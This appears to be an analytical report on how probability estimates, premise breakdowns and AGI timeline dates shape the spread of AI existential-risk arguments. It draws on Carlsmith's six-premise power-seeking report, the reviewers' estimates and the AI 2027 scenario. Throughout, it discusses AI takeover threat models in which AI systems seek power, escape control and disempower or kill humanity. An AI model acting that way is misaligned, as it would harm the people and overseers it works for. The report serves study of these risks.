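# Do explicit probability estimates help AI risk arguments spread?

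## Probabilities in AI risk arguments and what counts as uptake

Many people who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe give a probability. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with humanity's) will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Others make similar arguments without a figure, and some decline to give one when asked.

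People who fear AI disagree about whether explicit probability estimates help their arguments spread. Defenders think a figure lets a stranger see at once how serious the speaker is and gives them both something to compare. Critics think listeners focus on the figure, find no data behind it, and reject the argument too. Some of these critics are among the most worried people in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has asked people to stop exchanging such numbers.

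### What the numbers are

A probability in this debate is nearly always a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. The more familiar kind is a measured frequency. In 1662, for example, the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone could check that figure by redoing the sums. A probability of human extinction can't be checked this way because there are no past cases to count.

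*What is "p(doom)"?*, a page on the reference site AISafety.info, explains the alternative with a sports match. A spectator who gives team A a 20% chance of winning would consider odds of 4 to 1 against it a fair bet, even if the two teams have never met. Suppose team A's best striker may be injured. The spectator might say 30% if she plays and 10% if she doesn't. Each of these is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming another is true. If she is as likely to play as not, the two figures average to the original 20%.

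Subjective probabilities can still be tested. If someone gives the outsider a 20% chance in each of hundreds of matches, the outsider should win about a fifth of them. Forecasting tournaments use this idea to score people's predictions, and those with a record of unusually accurate forecasts are called superforecasters. The method requires a clear outcome and a deadline. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that setting a deadline and waiting is not a good way to test a prediction that all humans will die.

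AI risk arguments contain three kinds of number. The best known is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates that range from effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

A premise probability is the probability of one step in the argument, usually given that the earlier steps hold. An example is the chance that an advanced AI escapes human control, given that somebody builds one. Estimates of premise probabilities are much scarcer than estimates of the total. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) split the total into four parts and knew of no survey that had asked experts for any of them.

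The remaining kind is a timeline median, the year by which a forecaster thinks a stated AI milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. It contains no estimate of danger, but it accounts for much of the persuasive effect, because a threat two years off feels different from one forty years off. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, remarks that neither Silicon Valley nor the public can get enough of timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. When the columnist Ross Douthat introduced the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to his audience, he led with the year 2027.

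### How two people can both say "10%" and disagree

Ord and Hubinger both give estimates near 10%, but for different outcomes. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone dying, while Ord's is for an existential catastrophe, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia in which many people are still alive. Estimates also depend on the period they cover. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance per decade would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), while a 10% chance per century would be only about 1% per decade. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, but the calculation shows how much the period matters.

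Even one person's answer depends heavily on which outcome the question is about. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published a breakdown in 2023 that *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out as diagrams. He gave 22% to an AI takeover. He gave 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover and another 9% to most humans dying in some other way around the time people build powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, for a total of 20%. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI. He could honestly have given 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom).

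People who agree can also end up quarrelling because they define doom differently. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both think humanity will very probably lose control to AI and both doubt that the AI will kill everyone. Alice counts loss of control as doom and says 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in control.

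Conditions are harder to spot than outcomes or dates, because speakers so often leave them out. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe given that advanced AI exists by 2100, and a 50% chance that it will exist by then. Ignoring any catastrophe from weaker systems, the overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe given advanced AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

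A second person also says "10%" but means 10% given advanced AI. If she too thinks advanced AI is 50% likely, her overall figure is 5%. The two seem to agree, but their estimates differ by a factor of two. Ord's numbers resemble the first person's. He started from roughly a 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century, so his overall estimate of 10% implies about 20% if such AI arrives.

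Risk estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. Yudkowsky's first objection in a thread reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* is that a useful estimate has to depend on the action taken. Christiano's 22% for takeover assumed realistic efforts to prevent one, and he thought the figure might be 50% with no policy effort at all. A reader who sees only "22%" can't tell whether it is the risk with precautions or without them.

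### From a forum comment to the newspapers

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site about careful reasoning. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that one reason was that frightening numbers get noticed. He wrote that the astronomer Martin Rees had given a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century* and "people paid attention." Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world in general, with AI as only one possible cause.

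The expression p(doom) remained in-group shorthand for more than a decade. Yudkowsky recalls spending twenty years telling people to stop swapping AI timelines at parties, after which they took up p(doom) instead. People also noticed that "doom" was vague. *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of much of the future's moral value.

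The term p(doom) came into wide use in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. Reporters started asking executives and officials for their figures. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) described p(doom) as a serious metric among researchers, policymakers and industry leaders, but noted that there is no standard method for calculating it. After the warnings by Anthropic staff in September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported a rise in questions about p(doom), and Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream."

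### Quoted, believed, used

The spread of a catchphrase is weak evidence about the spread of an argument, which this report calls uptake. Uptake has three degrees: people quote the argument, believe it, or use it in a decision.

Quotation is the easiest form of uptake to measure, by counting the articles, posts and speeches that repeat a warning. A better measure would also record how accurately they repeat the claim, and numerical estimates have a poor record here. In two cases, writers whose subject was the number itself repeated the figure correctly but changed what it referred to. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" exactly, but a few paragraphs later restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which shortens the deadline by about six years. Growiec and Prettner cite Ord for the probability of human *extinction* by 2100, though Ord was estimating the wider category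 of existential catastrophe.

Evidence of belief has to come from the audience. The simplest design is to ask the same people before and after they meet the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used this design at Harvard. Comparing different groups is much less informative. Before the event, the Harvard audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment, while AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to come, which probably explains a lot of the gap, but the wording also differed slightly, and the Harvard form offered ranges to tick while the AI researchers typed in a figure. A before-and-after design avoids most of these problems, but it can't separate the effect of any number the speakers mentioned from the effect of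 everything else they said. To do that, an experimenter has to randomly assign readers to see the same argument with or without the figure.

Anchoring, the pull that a number already seen exerts on later estimates, complicates all such measurements. Suppose two people would have said 2% and 30% if asked cold, but after reading "one in ten" they say 5% and 20%. Their answers are now closer although neither has learned anything about AI, and a pollster who treats them as independent opinions will partly be counting the original figure again. Anchoring differs from sensibly deferring to someone who has thought about the question far longer, which is why the forum writer MichaelA moves his own view toward Ord's in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. But he also worries that readers will anchor too strongly on the table in Ord's book, and asks people to share "independent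 impressions", what they would think before taking anyone else's opinion into account. Giving a range doesn't remove the problem. A commenter on Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains of readers who come away "anchored to the lowest number" in it. So a reader who moves from 2% to 8% after an essay containing "10%" may have absorbed the figure without any of the reasoning.

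Use is the hardest to show, because it requires a decision that a different number would have changed. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is 0.1% of the world's population. He uses this number to argue for acting, but it is a *change* in probability, so the result is the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 50%. Gowers also gives a plainer reason for joining, which is that he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were high. An outsider can't easily tell whether the arithmetic persuaded him or only describes a choice he would have made anyway.

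An estimate can also be widely quoted, and apparently believed by the person who gave it, with little visible effect on that person's actions. Growiec and Prettner wrote in 2025 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews while their companies continued to develop AI.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that numbers make an argument portable, comparable and credible. The main support for it is that a probability given in words can hide almost any opinion. AISafety.info tells of an interviewer who asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said she was an optimist, but when asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. Many people would find a 15% chance of catastrophe terrifying, and without the follow-up question nobody would have known that was her estimate. *In partial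 defence of p(doom)* argues that an AI company employee who answers "below 1%" probably hasn't met the arguments, that one who answers "80%" is ready to discuss what to do, and that either answer leads naturally to "why?" Shendruk concedes that numbers add credibility, but objects to it. She writes that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and adds authority to what she considers a wild claim.

The other hypothesis is that numbers distract people from the reasoning and make the argument easier to dismiss. King argues that explicit probabilities are strange to most people, so attaching one to an already strange claim gives them two reasons to stop listening. He also thinks a high p(doom) has become a badge of membership that outsiders mock. He points out that campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without leading with a probability. The comparison is weaker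 than he allows, since those campaigners could point to bombed cities and temperature records. Critics who call p(doom) baseless also object to its false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows.

Displacement can happen even when the writer is trying to prevent it. Alex Bates opens *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a funder's essay contest, with a "headline figure" of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, then immediately says the whole point of the essay is that such averages mislead. Yudkowsky objects that two people with the same number "may have wildly different models" of what will happen, and compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. Harford notes that people forecast to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. He doubts that exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good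 way to start a serious conversation about AI.

Neither camp reported measurements. King labels his essay "complete speculation", informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and the partial defence draws on its author's own conversations. The different settings may account for some of the disagreement. In a face-to-face conversation, the listener can ask what "doom" covers and why the speaker chose 20%, which someone reading a headline can't do. Even the partial defence concedes that p(doom) isn't particularly worth spreading as a meme, and that two people who already know the arguments have better things to discuss.

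If probability estimates help arguments spread, readers who see one should retell the case more completely and shift their views further than readers of the same text without one. If the estimates displace the arguments, those readers should remember the number, forget the reasons and trust the writer less. Both hypotheses could be true at different degrees of uptake, because a number that helps get a warning into a headline may also make readers less likely to believe it.

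## Breaking the risk into premises and multiplying

A writer can list the steps that would lead to catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply, rather than state a single p(doom). The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It examines the worry that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith used numbers because he thought they would convey his guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and make it easier for people to disagree with him productively. He also asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

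### Six premises and their product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. Each estimate below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What it claims about the period up to 2070 | Estimate | Product so far |
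|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
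| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six premises were more likely true than false, but multiplying his estimates for all six gave about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when there is no strong incentive to.

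Small changes in the estimates change the product a lot. Raising each of the first five estimates by ten points gives about 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives about 1.8%. These totals differ by a factor of more than six, though few people would call ten points a serious disagreement on questions like these. A ten-point change matters most for the lowest estimates, because going from 40% to 50% multiplies the total by 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

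A reader can also change the probability of one premise. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will be feasible before 2070 can set that premise to 100%, which raises the overall estimate to about 8%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Bates looked for the revised premises and couldn't find them. Carlsmith could have reached about 10% by doubling the disempowerment estimate to 80%, which would mean he had lost faith in people's ability to contain a failure. He could also have reached it by adding eight points to each of the first five premises, which would mean he had become slightly more pessimistic about all five. Without the revised premises, a reader who disagrees with the new figure doesn't know which change to dispute.

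### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. Its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for a rough probability for each premise, on the grounds that even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible" or "unlikely". Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the twelve public reviews and puts the answers side by side. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

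The reviewers' totals range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The median is just under 3%. The table shows estimates from Carlsmith and four of the reviewers, along with the superforecasters' medians after they discussed the questions as a group.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous engineer | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
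|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | no answer | 70% | 98% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 1% |

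The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both put the risk at 2%, so they would appear to agree in a survey that collected only p(doom), but they agree about almost nothing else. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. He also thinks safe ones probably won't be much harder to build than dangerous ones, but he expects serious trouble if they are. If the systems are feasible, his premises imply a risk of about 17%, roughly twice what Carlsmith's imply. The engineer is confident that people will be able to build the systems, but expects people to catch the problems before the damage reaches a trillion dollars.

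Kokotajlo and Thorstad are at opposite ends of the range, but they nearly agree about timelines and both give 98% for catastrophe. Most of the gap between them comes from two premises, so they could debate those and skip the question of when AI will arrive. Kokotajlo's estimate is 750 times Thorstad's for alignment difficulty and 190 times for disempowerment.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ on disempowerment. The superforecasters were more worried than he was about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty, but they gave disempowerment 5% where he gave 40%. Bates found a gap at the same step when 42 readers of forums that discuss AI risk answered similar questions. Their average probability for disempowerment was 57% overall and 76% among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, while the two groups' answers to the other questions were fairly close.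 Bates concluded that advocates should focus on explaining why a misbehaving AI would be hard to contain, since non-experts already accept that alignment is difficult. An advocate couldn't get this advice from a single p(doom), though Bates didn't test whether following the advice changes anyone's mind.

The breakdown also separates disputes about facts from disputes about values. The superforecasters gave a 40% probability to the claim that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. Carlsmith considers that step largely a matter of ethics, and says he is therefore less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

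Finding where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed didn't settle the disagreement. Carlsmith said he had moved somewhat toward the superforecasters, but not heavily, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions decades away. The format also works badly for people who think about the problem differently. Soares merged several premises and used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about. According to a newsletter summary posted under Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, his shorter timelines rested on such a different argument that they were hard to turn into a concrete disagreement with the report.

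There are also signs that reviewers anchored on Carlsmith's own estimates, which were in the report they read. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, repeated Carlsmith's figures for three premises in a row. They may have agreed with him, and 80% is a round number, but it would be a mistake to count these estimates as independent.

### What other writers repeated

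Writers who summarise or dispute the report tend to focus on the final figure. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary written as a course project, explains that the report multiplies the probabilities of several steps, then gives the 5% and the later rise to more than 10%, but its opening summary doesn't list the six estimates. Under Soares's comments, another reviewer wrote that a public response had been necessary because the 5% was "just way too low".

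People who wanted to do further work used the premises instead. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, has an appendix that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's one by one and leaves out his percentages.

Bates's essay depended on explicit probabilities. Bates searched two forums for arguments that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave each a probability, and found eleven: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Bates had to leave out two of the field's most influential works, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky, because neither contains probability estimates. Bates is a health economist who admitted to being years out of date on AI risk, so the format did let someone from another field work on the argument. Recognition from a funder also helped, since Bates was entering a prize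 contest whose announcement presented Carlsmith's report as a model.

These few documents are nearly all by people who already took AI risk seriously, so they provide little evidence about newspapers or the wider public. One commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews praised the table for showing which disagreements led to which conclusions. But some of the detail got lost even among these readers. Another commenter asked for the actual questions, because the "timelines" column didn't specify which year it referred to.

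### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. This method can make almost anything look unlikely. In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages and put Trump's chances at about 2%.

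Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate depended more on the number of steps in the argument than on anything about AI. If people who want to seem reasonably uncertain say about 50% at every step, then n steps give a final probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's estimate falls between them.

The main error, on this account, is a failure to update on the earlier steps. Suppose that the world's institutions are either competent or incompetent, with equal probability, and that catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 90% chance if the institutions are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. Looked at separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

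0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365, or about 37%.

The first failure is strong evidence that the institutions are incompetent, so the second failure should get 82% and the third 89%. Somebody who keeps saying 50% is multiplying correctly but using the wrong numbers. Soares thinks that later estimates should often be this extreme and that people rarely make them extreme enough.

Soares's own estimates multiplied to 77% with Carlsmith's three-premise version of the argument, but to 69% with all six premises. He took the drop as a sign that he, too, had failed to correct fully for the fallacy.

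Soares also showed that the bias can run the other way. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community is competent and careful. Somebody trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. He was showing that whichever outcome has to meet all the conditions ends up looking unlikely. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly worries that framing the problem as avoiding catastrophe, instead of reaching a state of safety, pushes Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers toward low estimates of the risk.

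Carlsmith expected some of this. He warns in his report that people may underestimate how closely the premises are connected, and he includes the three-premise version as a check. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, though, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

Carlsmith's better reply, printed alongside Soares's comments, is that some claims really do require many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating such a claim as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, and Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum for this one, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to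 fail to solve it. He also objected to the survival argument, because humanity might survive even if one of the three conditions failed. But he conceded part of Soares's case, saying he had been thinking of revising his disempowerment estimate because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from runaway AI may be one that can't stop it.

One way to look for the bias is to ask people for the total risk directly and compare it with the product of their premise probabilities. Good Judgment added this question for the superforecasters, whose median total was 1%, while their median premise probabilities multiply to 0.2%. Part of that gap could be an artefact of multiplying medians, but some individual answers had larger gaps. One superforecaster gave premise probabilities that multiply to about 0.4% and a total of 15%. In Bates's survey the gap was much smaller, with a direct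 estimate of 23.2% and a product of 18.7%.

Each product is lower than the direct estimate, as Soares would predict. Kokotajlo's premises, for example, multiply to about 44%, but the total he gave was 65%. A writer who publishes only the product may therefore be publishing a number they don't believe. A long list of steps can make a product too low, but a vivid story can also make a direct estimate too high, so the gap doesn't prove that the direct estimates are better.

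### Why the spread around each premise matters

Soares and Carlsmith debated the best single number for each premise. Bates argues that the range of plausible numbers matters just as much. Suppose an argument has two unrelated premises, and 10%, 50% and 90% seem equally plausible for each. The table shows the product for each of the nine combinations.

| | Second premise 10% | Second premise 50% | Second premise 90% |
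|---|---|---|---|
| **First premise 10%** | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| **First premise 50%** | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **First premise 90%** | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The mean of the nine is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. The median is only 9%, because one low premise is enough to make the product low even when the other is high. The mean and median move further apart as the number of premises grows and as the uncertainty about each widens.

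Bates analysed the survey answers with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer for the first premise, another's for the second and so on, multiplies them to get the risk in one simulated world, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates advised funders to stop preparing for an average risk that may not describe any real world, and to spend more on finding out whether ours is one of the dangerous ones.

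The headline figure of 1.6% is harder to defend. It is a geometric mean of the odds, an average that very low values pull down strongly. Readers of Bates's forum version asked why anyone should prefer it. If the nine worlds in the table are equally likely, the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean, 25%. The median describes a typical world instead. Bates accepted that the geometric mean might not be the best summary and repeated that any single number would mislead. By then the same survey answers had produced four figures: 1.6% from the simulation, 9.7% from multiplying the ordinary averages, 18.7% from multiplying averages of the odds, and 23.2% from asking people directly. Someone who sees only the headline figure can't tell how much of it comes from the respondents and how much from the choice of average.

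Another reader objected that the method can't distinguish between two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first is certain that survival depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and doesn't know which. The simulation treats them identically, although only the second believes in separate safe and dangerous worlds.

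The method also assumes that the premises are unrelated, which is close to the mistake that Soares described. If the two premises in the example always moved together, the only possible totals would be 1%, 25% and 81%. The median would rise from 9% to 25%, and the mean from 25% to about 36%. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" to links between premises, but found only limited signs of them in the survey and thought they were too weak to overturn the main result.

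Some later arguments keep the list of premises but avoid exact estimates. *The basic argument for AI safety* asks readers to accept only minimum probabilities, such as at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years. A minimum is easier to accept than a point estimate and doesn't imply much precision. But minimums shrink quickly when multiplied, and two premises at 1% each guarantee only a 1 in 10,000 chance. A critic still disputed the argument premise by premise, first arguing that because superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, it is very unlikely to arrive in the next one.

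## Giving a date for powerful AI

The critic who spread the arrival of superintelligence over a great many decades was giving a vague forecast of its date. Most people in the debate name a year, usually their median. Someone whose median for AGI is 2030 may think an earlier year is the single most likely.

### The median and the most likely year

Suppose a forecaster holds these views about AGI at the start of 2026. The numbers are made up, but the shape is typical.

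| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The running total passes 50% during 2030, so 2030 is the median. The median is later than the mode because AGI can come only a year or two before 2027 but many decades after it. The forecaster could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 78% chance that AGI will arrive later.

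Real forecasts have the same shape. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland put a 10% chance on this happening by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 90% date is almost 41 years after his median, which is only two and a half years after his 10% date. Kokotajlo's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Their medians are about two years apart, so a reader who compares only the medians will miss their biggest disagreement, over whether the milestone could take until the second half of the century.

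### Cotra's biological anchors

For several years the field's best-known date came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she used biology as a guide.

Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 32 years, and perhaps training an AI takes a similar amount. Her highest anchor was the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted these and four intermediate anchors, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets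 would grow. She estimated that the chance that someone could afford the training run would reach 50% around 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

The date may have influenced people who hadn't built the model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Lifland and Kokotajlo back several years. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, close to that of Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, and had moved to 2038 by January 2024. Lifland can't remember exactly why he changed his mind, but he thinks digesting Cotra's update may have been part of it.

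Yudkowsky rejected the report's biological premises and said nobody knew the date. When people pressed him on which way Cotra was wrong, he said her timelines were too long. Years later, in an argument on LessWrong, he said she would have done better to say "I don't know." Another member replied that Yudkowsky had implied a date of around 2028–2030 through his bets, his jokes and his choice of whom to criticise. People attributed a year to him even though he refused to name one, and his refusal made his forecast harder to score than Cotra's.

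People may also give a late date to seem sensible. One reader discussing the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had pushed such estimates later, but admitted that this is very hard to test. Lifland says that in 2021 he deliberately corrected for a bias toward short timelines among people who work on AI safety. In hindsight, that correction made his forecast worse.

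### A scenario with a year in its title

In April 2025 a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027*. The scenario describes an AI company that automates its own programming and research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI later kills almost everyone.

*AI 2027* has AGI arriving in 2027, earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The first footnote calls the scenario's date "something like our mode" and says their medians were "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says they kept the year because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because it "would be annoying to change".

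A scenario's date may also not be the mode, even if the scenario is built from likely events. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the team tried to depict the most likely course of the big developments, then filled in details that were individually unlikely. One critic pointed out that choosing the most likely next event at every step makes the whole story too fast. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking six. A story in which every step takes its most likely time ends after ten months, which has a 0.6% chance of happening. The most likely number of slow steps is four, so the most likely total is 6 × 1 + 4 × 6 = 30 months.

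The scenario reached people whom Cotra's report never had. Kevin Roose wrote about it in *The New York Times*, and in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read it. This shows that the argument reached the upper levels of the US government, but not whether it changed a decision or how much giving a year helped it spread. The scenario's vivid plot, its famous blogger co-author, and the reputation Kokotajlo had earned with a 2021 scenario that got many things right may also have helped. A randomised experiment could test the date's effect by comparing readers of the same story set in 2027, set in 2040 or with no date.

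People in the field disagreed about whether the title "AI 2027" was wise. Yudkowsky thought it gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, partly at the expense of others trying to raise the alarm. One defender doubted any other title would have attracted as many readers. Another argued that if AI still looks like a normal technology at the end of 2027, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected its credibility. Kokotajlo said he would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected in time, and that in hindsight he preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

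### The model behind the date

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, published the modelling that accompanied the scenario. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their overall forecasts, along with that of three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, were:

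| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and works out how long a task can be before an AI fails too often. In early 2025 this "time horizon" was about 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and they assumed it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half of work, about ten doublings away. Lifland guessed ten years, or about sixteen doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, sixteen doublings would take until spring 2031.

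They also gave a probability of 40–45% to a faster trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Even an endless series of them adds up to only

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

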